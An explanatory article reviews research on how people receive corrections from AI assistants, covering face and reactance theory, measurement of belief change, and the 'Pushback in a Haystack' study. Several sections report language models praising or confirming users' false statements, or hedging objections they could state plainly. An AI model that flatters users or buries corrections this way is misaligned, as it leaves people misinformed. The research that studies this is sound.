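# How people receive corrections from AI systems: tone, timing, framing and effect

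## What does it take for a correction to succeed?

An AI assistant corrects a user when it tells them that something they believe, assume or ask for is mistaken. People bring assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini exam revision, health worries, business plans and political opinions, and some of these rest on errors. How the developer trained the assistant largely determines whether it points out an error, but how the user receives the correction also affects whether they end up better informed. Psychologists, linguists and researchers in human–computer interaction run experiments on how users respond to corrections, and much of their theory comes from older work on how people correct and persuade one another.

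A student revising for an astronomy exam might ask an assistant to recommend search terms and resources on a claim she read in her textbook, that the number of sunspots peaks every hundred years. The claim is false, as the cycle lasts about eleven years. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), researchers at the University of Washington and five other institutions tested seven language models on requests like this. They made the false statements by filling wrong answers into multiple-choice exam questions.

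The student's request contains a false premise, an untrue assumption inside a question or instruction, and she has not asked whether it is true. An assistant can give her the search terms she asked for without correcting the error. It can also call the statement insightful. Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when that is not warranted. Pushback is any part of a response that disputes the user's claim or plan, whether or not the user takes it in, so researchers can count it from the text alone. None of these terms implies that the assistant is right, and a confident correction of a true statement still counts as a correction.

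### From pushback to action

A correction helps the student only if the model disputes the statement and she notices the objection, understands it, believes it, remembers it, and acts on it when she revises or sits the exam.

Whether a model disputes a claim depends only on the model, so researchers can test this step of a correction without human participants. *Pushback in a Haystack* compares how often a model disputes a statement when the user asks whether it is true with how often it does so when the user only asks for resources. A model that disputes the statement in the first case but not the second has the information it needs to dispute it in both.

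People often don't notice pushback. The student came for search terms and may skim past the one sentence that mentions an eleven-year cycle. Even if she reads it, she may misjudge how serious the error is. If the response calls her statement an oversimplification, she could reasonably conclude that a hundred years is roughly right and needs only a minor qualification. Or she may understand the objection and still trust her textbook, which would be reasonable, since textbooks are usually reliable and assistants do make mistakes.

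Memory matters because the exam is weeks away, and by then the student may have gone back to the figure she learned first. Repeating a false claim in order to refute it can also reinforce it, a difficulty that Malhotra and Pearce (2022) cite from misinformation research in *Facing Falsehoods*, their interview study of young Indians who correct older relatives on WhatsApp. The last step is follow-through, which is what the user does after a correction. The student would need to search for the eleven-year cycle and correct her notes. People can agree with advice and carry on as before, particularly when it concerns a diet or a purchase. The steps don't always happen in order. The student might write "eleven" in the exam because it seems the safer answer, while privately still trusting the book.

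The losses at each step multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the users who reach each step get past it. Then about 53% (0.9^6) get through all six. If only 30% get past noticing and the other rates stay the same, about 18% get through. Even if everyone who understood the argument believed it, that figure would rise only to about 20%.

Neglect, resentment and acceptance occur at different stages of receiving a correction. A user who neglects a correction did not notice or understand it, so she has no reason to resent the assistant. A user who resents a correction has noticed it. Her resentment may stop her from believing it, though an annoyed student can also look up the solar cycle and find that the assistant was right. A user who accepts a correction believes it, but the correction can still fail if she forgets it. An experimenter who records only that a belief did not change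 cannot tell neglect from resentment, and the two call for conflicting remedies. A neglected correction probably needs to be plainer, while a resented one may need to be gentler, and gentle wording is easier to overlook.

Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, distinguish outcome resistance, the absence of change after a message, from motivated resistance, a state in which people want to keep their view and work to keep it. People in this state may avoid the message or contest its content, source or tactics. They may also give the unwelcome information little weight, or rehearse the reasons for what they already think. If our student were motivated in this way, she might object that old sunspot records are unreliable, dismiss the assistant as a program that makes things up, or decide that the point will never come up in the exam. A neglected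 correction also produces outcome resistance, but without this effort.

### Face and reactance

Two theories help explain why people resist a correction they have read and understood. One concerns face, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the positive social value a person claims in an encounter with others. The linguists Brown and Levinson built a theory of polite speech around it in *Politeness* (1987). They distinguish positive face, the wish that others approve of one's self-image, from negative face, the wish to be free of imposition. An act that goes against either wish is a face-threatening act, and speakers commonly soften such acts with hints, hedges and compliments.

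Correcting people can imply that they are misguided or incompetent, so someone who corrects a relative or a colleague tends to want both to put the error right and to stay polite. Malhotra and Pearce describe indirectness as a way of managing face in which speakers avoid putting their meaning on record. This is polite, but it makes the meaning easier to miss. Following the linguist Helen Spencer-Oatey, they also divide directness into explicitness, which is how unambiguously a message conveys its meaning, and bluntness, which is how little the speaker softens it. "That figure is wrong, and it is an easy one to mix up. The cycle lasts about eleven years" is explicit without being especially blunt.

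Scholars have challenged Brown and Levinson's claim that their theory of politeness holds across cultures. More recent work treats politeness as a judgement that the people in an exchange make using the norms of their relationship, group and society. On that view, no wording is polite everywhere, and a softened correction that seems considerate in one place may seem evasive in another.

Reactance is the resistance people feel when a message seems to threaten their freedom to choose what to do or think. *Understanding Psychological Reactance*, a 2015 review by Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, traces the theory to the psychologist Jack Brehm, who first proposed it in 1966. Brehm described a "motivational arousal" to re-establish the threatened freedom (quoted in *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*). Fransen and colleagues note that reactance can arise even when the message is in the receiver's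 best interest, and that it can lead people to do more of what the message discouraged, which is called a boomerang effect. In a widely used account, the communication researchers Dillard and Shen treat reactance as anger and counter-arguing so closely intertwined that neither alone describes it.

Face and reactance overlap, since a threat to freedom is also a threat to negative face, but they do not always predict the same problems. Telling the student that the solar cycle lasts eleven years makes her lose a little face but hardly any freedom. In the experiment in *Polite But Boring* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), a user mentions a plan to have a burger, fries and a Coke, and a chatbot replies that he should not, and should eat fruit, vegetables and grains instead. That reply implies poor judgement and also gives an order. Reactance probably matters more for corrections of plans than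 for corrections of facts, except where a fact is tied to a way of life or a political loyalty.

Both theories describe dealings between people, so they do not settle whether a correction is easier or harder to take from a chatbot. The student may have less face to lose, because a chatbot is not her teacher or classmate and nobody else has to see the exchange. But she may also find instructions from a machine more irritating than the same words from a friend.

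### How experiments measure reception

The basic way to measure a correction's effect is to have people rate their belief before and after it. In the human part of *Pushback in a Haystack*, crowdworkers rated the accuracy of five false statements on a scale from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). For each statement, they gave a rating, read a model's response to a student's request for resources on it, and rated it again. The researchers told participants that they were judging the quality of the suggested search terms, and asked them to list three. This cover story matters because people who know that a study is about false statements will look for the error, which a student looking for reading would not do.

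A person's rating of a false claim can fall after a correction for reasons other than the correction. People change their answers when they think about a question twice, or when they guess what the researcher wants. Regression to the mean can also lower ratings. If a study recruits people because they rated a false claim as very likely true, some of them will have rated it unusually high that day, and their next rating will tend to be lower whatever they read in between. To account for this, researchers randomly assign participants to a correction group or a control group, which gives the same ratings at the same times but reads something without the correction. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except what they read. Belief change is then the change in the correction group's ratings minus the change in the control group's.

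The conclusions a study can draw depend on what its control group reads. *Pushback in a Haystack* randomly assigned people to responses with different mixtures of pushback and affirmation (praise for the user's statement, or confirmation of it), and no group read something unrelated. Differences between those groups can show the effect of the wording, but part of the change within any one group may come from answering twice.

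Studies use different scales, so researchers often report belief change as an effect size called d. This is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. In this example, which uses invented numbers, 200 people rate the sunspot statement from 1 to 5, with 100 in each group.

| Invented data | Mean before | Mean after | Change |
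|---|---|---|---|
| Correction group | 3.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 |
| Control group | 3.8 | 3.6 | −0.2 |

The belief change is −0.9 − (−0.2) = −0.7 points. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4, then d = 0.7 / 1.4 = 0.5, ignoring the sign. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Both groups started at 3.8, so if the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the correction group ends up rating the false statement lower than about 69% of the control group.

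Some researchers instead divide by the standard deviation of the changes, which is usually smaller than that of the ratings because most people's second rating is close to their first. If the changes have a standard deviation of 1.0, the same data give d = 0.7, so two studies can report different effect sizes for the same shift in belief. The estimated shift is also subject to chance. With a hundred people per group and that standard deviation, the 95% interval around the 0.7-point belief change runs from about 0.4 to 1.0 points.

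An average shift doesn't show how many people changed their ratings. A shift of 0.7 points beyond the control group could come from most people becoming slightly less sure, or from 35 in every hundred dropping two points while the other 65 stayed the same. The second pattern would be expected if most users had overlooked the correction and the rest had accepted it. The effect size, d, also doesn't show where people end up. In the invented data, the correction group finishes at 2.9, close to "neither accurate nor inaccurate", so many of its members presumably still think the statement is true. The share of people who end up rejecting the false claim is therefore useful alongside the effect size.

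To test whether a correction lasts, researchers ask the same people to rate their belief again days or weeks later. They have to ask the control group again too, since beliefs drift even without a correction. The main hazard is drop-out. If people who were irritated by the correction are less likely to return, its effect will look more durable than it was.

Researchers need separate measures for resentment and belief. Early theorists thought they could only infer reactance from its effects, as *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* recounts, but researchers now mostly ask people directly. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* gives the usual questions. Participants rate how far they agree that the message threatened their freedom to choose, or tried to make a decision for them, manipulate them or pressure them. Other items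 ask whether they felt irritated, annoyed, aggravated or angry, and whether their thoughts were mostly unfavourable. Cox and colleagues used the same threat and anger items on a seven-point agreement scale, alongside questions about whether the message was persuasive and convincing. *Salzburger State Reactance Scale (SSR Scale)* (Sittenthaler, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues, 2015) divides momentary reactance into the experience itself, aggressive intentions and negative attitudes. Researchers compute d for these scales too, so a reader has to check whether a given d measures anger or belief.

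### Approval of the response and change in the belief

An approval rating is a user's immediate judgement of a response, such as a thumbs-up, a satisfaction score or a choice between two answers. Participants in *Pushback in a Haystack* gave something similar when they said whether each response was clear and helpful, and they answered a separate question about the statement's accuracy. The separation is necessary because a user's opinion of a response doesn't show whether they still believe the claim. A student who finds three good search terms in a reply but overlooks the pushback can honestly call the reply helpful and go on believing in the hundred-year cycle. Another may be annoyed, press thumbs-down, then look up the cycle and correct her notes. In practice, ratings and outcomes do diverge, and they sometimes move in opposite directions.

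Belief change is the difference between two ratings, minus the control group's difference, whereas an approval rating is a single score that reflects tone, length, layout and everything else about the reply. An approval rating also reflects only what the user is aware of, so someone who never saw the correction cannot rate it.

Approval is still worth measuring, because a user who finds an assistant's corrections unbearable may stop using it and receive no more of them. Cox and colleagues measured how persuasive people found a message, not what they later ate, but they cite earlier work by Dillard and colleagues as showing that perceived effectiveness influences actual effectiveness. This is a fair reason to collect such ratings when nobody can observe the belief or behaviour itself. It is a better reason to ask whether the message was convincing than to collect a thumbs-up, which the student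 might give for the search terms alone.

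## Do users notice that they have been corrected?

Many users probably do not notice, although researchers have mostly inferred this from what people believe after reading a response, without asking them what they noticed. The most direct evidence on AI assistants comes from *Pushback in a Haystack*, which first measured how language models word their objections to false statements, then tested whether 300 people who read some of the models' responses became less likely to believe the statements.

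### How models word their objections

The researchers made the false statements from exam questions in MMMLU, a translated version of a widely used benchmark. Each question has four options, giving one true statement and three false ones. They used 179 questions in each of five languages (English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba), for a total of 2,685 false statements and 895 true ones. The English original has some wrong answer keys, so a few of the "false" statements may be true.

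Each statement appeared in three kinds of prompt. The verify prompt asks whether the statement is true. In the novice prompt, a student revising for an exam asks for search terms or resources, sometimes attributing the statement to a textbook, a teacher, a friend or the internet. In the expert prompt, a professor asks for academic papers, sometimes citing a colleague or personal research. The seven models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Small 4, Gemma 4 E4B, Aya Expanse 32B and two sizes of Qwen 3.5.

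To compare the responses, the researchers marked four types of phrase in them, two of pushback and two of affirmation.

| Phrase type | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | Says directly that the statement is false or needs correcting | "is false" |
| Indirect pushback | Hedges, qualifies or contrasts without calling the statement false | "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" |
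| Praise | Compliments the statement | "excellent and insightful" |
| Confirmation | Treats the statement as true, at least in part | "validates your finding" |

Two native speakers of each language labelled a sample of lines, and another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, labelled the full set. The model agreed with the native speakers fairly well but had most trouble with indirect pushback. The labels cover only phrases that a reader without subject knowledge could recognise as agreeing or disagreeing. A response that gives the length of the solar cycle as eleven years, without an "actually" or "however", is therefore labelled as having no pushback, though an astronomer would see the contradiction. A student would probably miss such a correction anyway.

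Of the responses to novice and expert prompts, 65.3% contained some pushback. Most models disputed a statement noticeably more often when the user asked whether it was true, and the two Qwen models had the smallest gap. Typically, fewer than half of the responses that pushed back explicitly refuted the statement, so the usual objection was a hedge or a contrast. A test that only counts pushback would score hedges and contrasts as successes along with explicit refutations.

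Models also disputed a claim less often when the student attributed it to a textbook than when she attributed it to a friend. This is partly reasonable, since textbooks are more reliable than friends. But a student has more reason to keep believing an error she learned from a textbook, so she needs a clearer objection than if she had heard it from a friend.

*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) examines the internals of language models to explain why they may help with a task without correcting a false claim in it. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which uses attention to draw on particular earlier words. The models detected the error whether or not they corrected it. When they failed to correct it, their early layers gave the false claim only about 0.6 times as much attention as when they did correct it. Their late layers gave it at least twice as much, but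 by then the models had already settled on doing the task. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but this account fits the finding that the same model can refute a statement when asked about it and help with it otherwise.

Even when a model pushed back, the objection took up little of the response. Responses to novice and expert prompts averaged 46.7 lines, of which two or three contained pushback. Across all models, 29.4% of these responses mixed pushback with affirmation, compared with 60.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most models tended to affirm first, so a student who read only the opening could think the assistant agreed with her.

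### What readers believed afterwards

For the human study, the researchers recruited 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese through Prolific, a website for paid surveys. Each of the study's four conditions used a different kind of response:

- explicit refutation, with no affirmation
- indirect pushback, with no affirmation
- affirmation followed by indirect pushback
- affirmation only

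Each participant read five responses to the novice prompt. Within each language, all four conditions used the same five false statements. The researchers chose statements that at least one model had failed to dispute even under the verify prompt, so that participants could not easily guess that they were false.

Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered belief in the false statements. After it, English speakers rated the false statement somewhat or very inaccurate 46.7% of the time and German speakers 43.8%, so more than half of the ratings were still neutral or on the side of the error. After indirect pushback, the figures were 28.7% and 28.6%. These percentages include people who already doubted the statement before they read anything.

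The gap between the two kinds of wording is large, but the estimate is imprecise. With 100 people per language and four conditions, each percentage is based on about 25 people who gave five ratings each. If those ratings were independent, the 95% interval around the 18-point gap among English speakers would run from about 6 to 30 points. The true uncertainty is greater, because one person's ratings tend to be similar and because the results may depend on which five statements people saw.

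The two conditions also differed in the amount of pushback. Explicit responses contained several refuting phrases and could also include hedges, whereas indirect responses had at most two lines of pushback. The study therefore can't separate the effect of directness from the effect of amount. The researchers used real model responses because they found it hard to generate artificial ones that fit each condition and still read naturally.

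In one respect, the study made corrections easier to notice than they are in ordinary use, because the researchers chose only responses whose pushback or affirmation appeared in the first fifth of the text. A student is presumably more likely to miss an objection on line 40 of a reply.

The researchers did not ask participants whether the response had disputed the statement, so an unchanged rating does not show whether someone overlooked the objection or rejected it. The better results for explicit refutation suggest that many readers of hedged responses missed the correction, since both groups read responses to the same false statements. But a flat "this is false" may also persuade people because it sounds more confident. Asking participants what the response had said about the statement would have helped to separate these explanations.

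*Pushback in a Haystack* warns against generalising from its participants. Many Prolific workers have experience evaluating AI output and an incentive to pay attention, so they may read more carefully than students do. But students, unlike paid participants, have a stake in the answer and might look harder at anything that seems to contradict their notes. It is hard to tell which difference matters more.

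### Differences between languages

The Chinese speakers differed in that only affirmation followed by indirect pushback significantly changed their beliefs. They may be used to disagreement that begins with a compliment and so recognize it, but this does not clearly explain why neither indirect pushback alone nor explicit refutation had a significant effect.

The groups also differed in education, with the Chinese speakers reporting the most, followed by the German and then the English speakers. Each language also had its own five statements and responses. The Chinese topics included history and psychology, while the English ones included geography and physics. With around 25 people per condition, chance could also have produced the pattern. I would want a replication before basing a rule for Chinese-language assistants on it.

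The evidence on how models write in different languages is firmer because it rests on far more responses. When models pushed back in Hindi, Chinese or Yoruba, most of their responses did so only indirectly. Four of the seven models used explicit refutation less in these languages than in English. *Pushback in a Haystack* connects this with the anthropological distinction between high-context cultures, whose members leave more unsaid, and low-context cultures, whose members tend to say things explicitly. On that account, models have picked up the habits of the people who wrote their training text.

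The results for praise fit this account poorly. Five of the seven models praised false statements most often in Hindi, although sociolinguists describe compliments as commonplace in American English and praise as more restrained in South and East Asia. Models may also be less capable in some languages, and hedge more because their confidence in the facts is lower. Two earlier studies found models more sycophantic outside English, but another found that they corrected false health queries more often in Hindi than in English.

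Labelling is harder across languages. Both German annotators would not count the German words for "vivid" and "practical" as praise, though the English words had seemed complimentary to the lead annotator. A response can therefore seem warmer or cooler in translation than the original does to a native reader.

The human study excluded Hindi and Yoruba speakers because the models did not consistently write natural-sounding responses in those languages. The study therefore has no evidence on how readers take indirect corrections in two of the languages where models use them most.

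### Why readers misread hedges

A word such as "possibly" can express doubt, or it can be a polite way of saying something the speaker is sure of. *Tactful or Doubtful?* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2006) tested how listeners interpret it. In the study, 810 people in France imagined a family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and also that they would "possibly" suffer from deafness. The two conditions are about equally common in France. For each one, participants rated how well every probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought, then said whether the doctor had spoken of a possibility out of uncertainty or tact.

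For deafness, 60% of participants thought the doctor was being tactful, compared with 17.4% for insomnia. This fits the paper's idea that people expect more politeness when the news is worse. Participants who thought the doctor was being tactful took the word to mean a probability of about 74% for deafness and 71% for insomnia, while those who thought the doctor was uncertain put it at 55% and 57%. Interpretations of the same word thus differed by 14 to 19 percentage points depending on the motive that listeners assumed.

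A correction can be misread in the same way. Suppose a response describes the student's hundred-year sunspot cycle as "possibly an oversimplification". If she takes "possibly" as tact, she will conclude that the figure is wrong, but if she takes it as doubt, she will conclude that the assistant isn't sure and will probably stay with her textbook. An error about sunspots is mild news, closer to insomnia than to deafness, so if the medical result carries over, most students would hear doubt. That is far from certain, because Bonnefon and Villejoubert tested one word in one imagined setting, and people may expect less tact from a chatbot than from their doctor.

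Speakers do soften their words to be polite, so listeners have some reason to suspect it. Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, asked 132 Americans to warn a friend about a 50% chance of something bad, choosing from seven phrases that ran from "a very small probability" to "quite probable". When the risk was that the friend's newly bought second-hand car would break down, 51% of the people who said they had tried to be tactful picked a phrase that understated it, compared with 14% of those who said they had simply tried to inform. A second scenario, about an investment, showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

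A language model's hedges are harder to interpret. If a model calls a statement false when asked to verify it but "an oversimplification" when asked for resources, the second wording does not reflect doubt about the fact. The reader sees only one of these responses, so they cannot compare the two. Hedges that understate the size of an error, such as "a minor adjustment", would mislead even a reader who trusted the assistant completely.

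### Praise before and after a correction

Managers, teachers and doctors often learn to place a criticism between two pieces of praise, a technique called the feedback sandwich. Models do the same when they affirm a statement, push back and then affirm it again. Advocates say the praise makes criticism easier to accept, while critics say it hides the criticism. *Sports Coaches’ Knowledge and Beliefs About the Provision, Reception, and Evaluation*, a study of coaches in high-performance sport, cites research in which the sandwich led people to overlook the negative part and draw overly positive conclusions. Most other experiments on the sandwich have measured performance or motivation instead.

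Henley and DiGennaro Reed (2015), in *Should You Order the Feedback Sandwich?*, had eight undergraduates do office tasks such as folding brochures in five-minute sessions. Four of them received feedback after each session. On average, their work rate rose by 3.4% over its starting level when the criticism came first, fell by 1.1% when it was sandwiched between two pieces of praise, and fell by 14.2% when it came last. The other four heard feedback just before a session, and they did best with no feedback. The sandwich worked best for two of the eight people. These averages are weak evidence for any particular order, partly because each person received each order on a different task, and because the feedback concerned the quality of the work while the researchers measured its speed.

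*Feedback sandwiches affect perceptions but not performance* reports two studies of written feedback that third-year medical students gave each other on their patient notes. The students, 20 in one study and 350 in the other, believed that feedback sandwiches improved their later work, but the researchers found no evidence that they did.

*Sandwich feedback* (Prochazka, Ovcari and Durinik, 2020) reports a more favourable result in a setting closer to an AI assistant. A computer gave 91 university students written feedback on a set of maths problems. Some read only an account of their mistakes, some read the same account between two general compliments, and some got no feedback. The sandwich group spent longer preparing for a second set of problems and solved more of them. The paper describes this as partial evidence, because the study tested only written feedback from a computer on a maths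 test. It also leaves open whether the order mattered or whether the compliments would have helped in any position. In *Good or Bad News First?* (Kinne, 2023), university students who heard something positive about their exam practice before something negative were more motivated to study than those who heard the negative part first.

The favourable studies don't show that an assistant should wrap its corrections in praise. The participants had done a task and knew that the feedback was about their performance, so they had reason to look for the criticism. Our student asked for search terms and doesn't expect feedback on her statement. The praise in the studies could also be about something other than the mistake. A manager might compliment a neat pile of brochures and then criticise the filing, and both comments can be true. When a model calls a false statement insightful and then qualifies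 it, the praise and the pushback concern the same claim, and a reader has to decide which to believe. Encouragement about something else, such as her choice to check the topic before the exam, would avoid this problem, though none of these studies tested it.

### Prompting a model to object

*Pushback in a Haystack* proposes a remedy based on the Qwen models' better record. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Over 95% of the Qwen models' reasoning texts contained the word "wait", usually a sign that the model was about to check something, compared with 17.6% for Mistral Small 4, 5.9% for Gemma 4 and 2.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

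The researchers therefore tried an intervention that Myra Cheng and colleagues had proposed. They started the model's output with the words "Wait a minute" and let the model continue from there. Because a language model generates each word based on the words before it, this opening makes it more likely to challenge the user's statement. The researchers tested the intervention on 500 novice and expert requests per model and language, using both the English phrase and a translation.

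Both versions could make models dispute false statements more often. In English, some models disputed them as often as they did with the verify prompt. In some cases, the phrase also reduced praise, confirmation and hedging, but it did not always remove them. The researchers did not show the new responses to readers, so they did not test whether people would notice these corrections more often.

Some of the models that improved also disputed more true statements. How much this matters depends on how often users are wrong. The benchmark has three false statements for every true one, whereas most of what people tell an assistant is presumably true. As an invented example, suppose 100 of every 1,000 requests contain a false premise. If the phrase raises pushback on those from 65% to 85%, it catches 20 more errors. If it also raises pushback on the 900 accurate requests from 5% to 10%, it wrongly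 corrects 45 more people.

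## Do blunt or softened corrections work better?

The better approach seems to depend on whether the assistant is correcting a false statement or a plan. English and German readers rejected a false statement more often after an explicit refutation than after a hedge, which is a reason for an assistant to correct such statements plainly. But a chatbot that plainly told people not to do something they were planning annoyed them and persuaded them less than a gentle suggestion did.

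Correcting a fact and advising against a plan are different tasks. The sunspot cycle lasts about eleven years regardless of what our student prefers, but whether she stays up all night to revise before the exam is her decision. The assistant can tell her how a night without sleep affects memory, though she may have already considered that. Sometimes a plan rests on a factual error. If she plans to skip a chapter because she wrongly thinks it isn't on the syllabus, the assistant can correct the error and let her change the plan herself. Researchers use words such as "correction" and "feedback" for both tasks, so it helps to check which one an experiment tested.

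### Advising against a plan

Cox and colleagues tested three ways for a chatbot to object to a plan. Each of their 158 American participants discussed two imagined plans with a chatbot that used only one of the three styles. One plan mainly affected the participant (diet, sleep or spending), and the other affected society (travel, water use or voting). The direct chatbot told participants what they should not do and what they should do instead. The polite one made a tentative suggestion, such as asking whether they had considered a lighter meal. The third style, which the researchers call verbal leakage, imitated a slip of the tongue. The chatbot let out a criticism, hesitated, and then offered a milder suggestion. For example, it called a new television "less necessary" before correcting itself.

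| | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (1 to 7) | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise (1 to 7) | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness (1 to 7) | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers saying that the plan would not change | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| Answers saying that the plan would change | 11% | 33% | 22% |

The last two rows come from an open question about what participants would now do. One researcher sorted the answers without knowing which chatbot had prompted them. The remaining answers came from people who had reconsidered but did not commit to changing.

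Polite wording did better than direct wording on nearly all the outcomes the researchers hoped to improve. The differences were d = 0.70 for anger, 0.77 for threat to freedom and 0.81 for persuasiveness, which are fairly large effects for a change of one or two sentences. Verbal leakage scored between the other two styles on persuasiveness and intentions but provoked about as much anger and sense of threat as direct wording, so a message can evidently irritate people and still persuade some of them. The anger was mild, since an average of 2.45 on this scale means that the typical participant disagreed that the message made them angry.

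Some participants found the polite chatbot dull, calling it "generic" and "bland", and one said they would "probably just forget about it". Yet participants rated the three styles about equally on whether the message grabbed their attention and made them stop and think. Each participant received only two of these messages, and boredom might matter more to someone who hears the same gentle suggestion every evening for a month.

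Besides being less polite, the direct chatbot was told that it did not need to give reasons, while the other two could and sometimes did. It also phrased its advice as an order. Participants may therefore have objected to the missing reasons or to the words "you should not", and the experiment can't separate these from directness itself. Cox and colleagues point out that participants' comments were mostly about style, which is some evidence that the missing reasons weren't the problem. But several people said that the chatbot had ignored them or had made up its mind beforehand, and a reason might have helped with that.

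The scenarios also limit the result. Participants read, for example, that they had high blood pressure and had resolved to eat less salt, and then had to tell the chatbot that they intended to eat fast food. Nobody was actually hungry or about to give up a meal. The person in the scenario had already accepted the advice and gone to the chatbot for help in deciding, so the chatbot was reminding people of their own resolution. A user who has made no such resolution might take direct wording worse. The percentages for intentions count each participant's two answers separately, so they are less certain than if all 316 answers were independent, but a gap between 11 of 102 answers and 36 of 110 is unlikely to be chance.

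Direct wording was less persuasive for plans that affected society, averaging 2.39, than for personal plans, averaging 2.84. One participant said the chatbot "had no place in pushing me to vote or not". People may be more used to reminders about their health than to chatbots commenting on their civic duties.

### Correcting a fact

The best experiments on tone and factual corrections predate today's assistants and concern people correcting each other on social media. In *Do the right thing*, Bode, Vraga and Tully (2020) showed 610 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a simulated Twitter feed in which a user claimed that pasteurising milk kills its nutrients. One group saw only the claim. The others also saw two replies that corrected it and linked to American health agencies. The replies gave the same facts in a neutral, affirming or insulting tone. The neutral version began "This isn't true",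 the affirming one began "I know it can be super confusing, but this isn't true", and the insulting one told the user not to be "stupid".

Participants who saw any of the corrections believed the claim less than those who saw none, and the tone made no detectable difference. They noticed the rudeness, and it made the original post seem less civil, though its wording was the same for everyone. With about 150 people per group, the 95% interval around a difference between two tones extends roughly 0.22 standard deviations either way, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. The participants were also bystanders, and a person who is being insulted may find it harder to take in the facts than someone who is only reading the exchange.

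In *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021) corrected the people who had made the mistake. They asked 2,228 Americans which of a series of real and fake headlines they would share. The 1,589 who chose a fake one then read a comment on their imagined post. The comment first said either that the article was "definitely not true" or that the commenter was "not sure" about it and it "might not be true". It then reported what the fact-checking website Snopes had found.

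Participants thought the hedged comment was more polite and less aggressive, and they had a slightly better opinion of whoever wrote it. But they did not accept the correction noticeably more, judging by their replies and their own accounts of how their view had changed. On a scale where 3 meant no change and 5 meant that the article now seemed much less accurate, the average was 3.54. Every participant received a correction, so there was no control group to show how much of this shift the correction caused. Martel and colleagues caution that failing to find an effect of style does not show that there is none.

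These studies softened corrections differently from *Pushback in a Haystack*, which may explain why their results seem to conflict with the advantage it found for explicit refutation. The Twitter comment was tentative only about the commenter's own opinion. Its next sentence said that Snopes had called the headline false, or that the website behind it "purposefully makes false stories". The rude and affirming replies about milk also stated the facts outright. Both studies varied the tone but kept the error obvious, whereas the indirect responses in *Pushback in a Haystack* never said that the statement was false. A two-sentence comment is also harder to overlook than a qualification in a long list of search terms.

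A field experiment on Twitter gave a less encouraging result for polite corrections. The MIT News article *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?* describes how Mosleh, Martel and two colleagues found 2,000 users who had posted false political news. Automated accounts that looked human replied to them with a hedged comment and a link to the correct information. Over the next 24 hours, the news sources these users retweeted were about 1% less accurate, and the language of their retweets was about 3% more toxic. The posts they wrote themselves did not get worse. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggests that a public correction draws attention away from accuracy and towards social concerns such as embarrassment. The experiment had no blunt replies, so it can't show whether politeness helped or hurt. It also measured what people shared next, so they may still have believed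 the correction.

An assistant normally corrects its user in private, which should remove most of the embarrassment. The user has also chosen to consult it, while the people corrected on Twitter had not asked for the comment. These differences suggest that the tone of a factual correction matters no more with an assistant than it did in these studies, and perhaps less. Clarity probably matters more, because the correction usually comes inside an answer to another question. These are guesses, since neither tone experiment involved an AI.

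### How sure the correction sounds

A correction's confidence can vary separately from its politeness. For example, "Only a fool would believe that, though I haven't checked" is rude but uncertain. The hedged comment about fake headlines changed both, because "I'm not sure" is less aggressive and less confident than "definitely not true."

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) varied how confident an AI sounded while keeping the content the same. The 304 American participants rated factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, read a short AI response to each, and then rated each one again. A language model had rewritten each response in three versions. One used hedges such as "I believe it might be", one stated the answer plainly, and one added expressions of certainty such as "undoubtedly".

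The plain version moved people furthest towards the AI's position, by 15.6 points on average, compared with 13.2 for the emphatic version and 10.6 for the hedged one. It was also the only version significantly more likely than the hedged one to make people switch sides on the question. The researchers tested the plain and emphatic versions against the hedged version but not against each other, so the evidence that plain wording beats emphatic wording is weaker than the evidence that both beat hedging. The emphatic version may have moved people less than the plain one because the word "undoubtedly" can make people doubt a claim.

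After each response, participants also said which side the AI had taken. They got this wrong in 9.8% of cases, and no more often for hedged responses than for unhedged ones. Hedged responses still changed their views less, so a hedge probably weakens a correction even for people who notice the objection. These responses were short and dealt only with the claim, however. In a long reply, a hedge may also make the objection harder to see.

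Responses with more facts, sources and statistics also changed people's views more. The extra detail in the comments about fake headlines made no difference, but it was only a remark about the website that had made up the story, and participants did not find the longer comment more informative. A correction seems to need reasons that address the claim itself.

In the factual part of the experiment, the AI was always right, but participants did not know this. They judged 63.3% of claims correctly before reading its plainly worded responses and 80.0% afterward, so they still got one claim in five wrong.

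An assistant should still express its doubts. Wu and colleagues recommend matching the confidence of the wording to the model's certainty. If the assistant is unsure whether the textbook is wrong, the student needs to know that, and she is right to be less persuaded by the correction.

### Why assistants seem preachy

Participants in the study of plans called the direct chatbot "bossy", "condescending" and "demanding". One said "I don't want a technological parent" and wanted to stay up watching television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". A belief rating would have counted that correction as a success, even though the participant resisted it.

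Softer wording did not end these complaints. Several people found the polite chatbot patronising, and one compared it to a parent. A participant who had used the verbal leakage chatbot objected that they "did not need a lesson on spending". These people minded advice that they had not asked for or already knew, and adding "perhaps" does little about that. To avoid sounding preachy, an assistant could say less, or tell users something they might not know. A person with high blood pressure has heard that vegetables are healthy, but may not know how much salt a particular meal contains.

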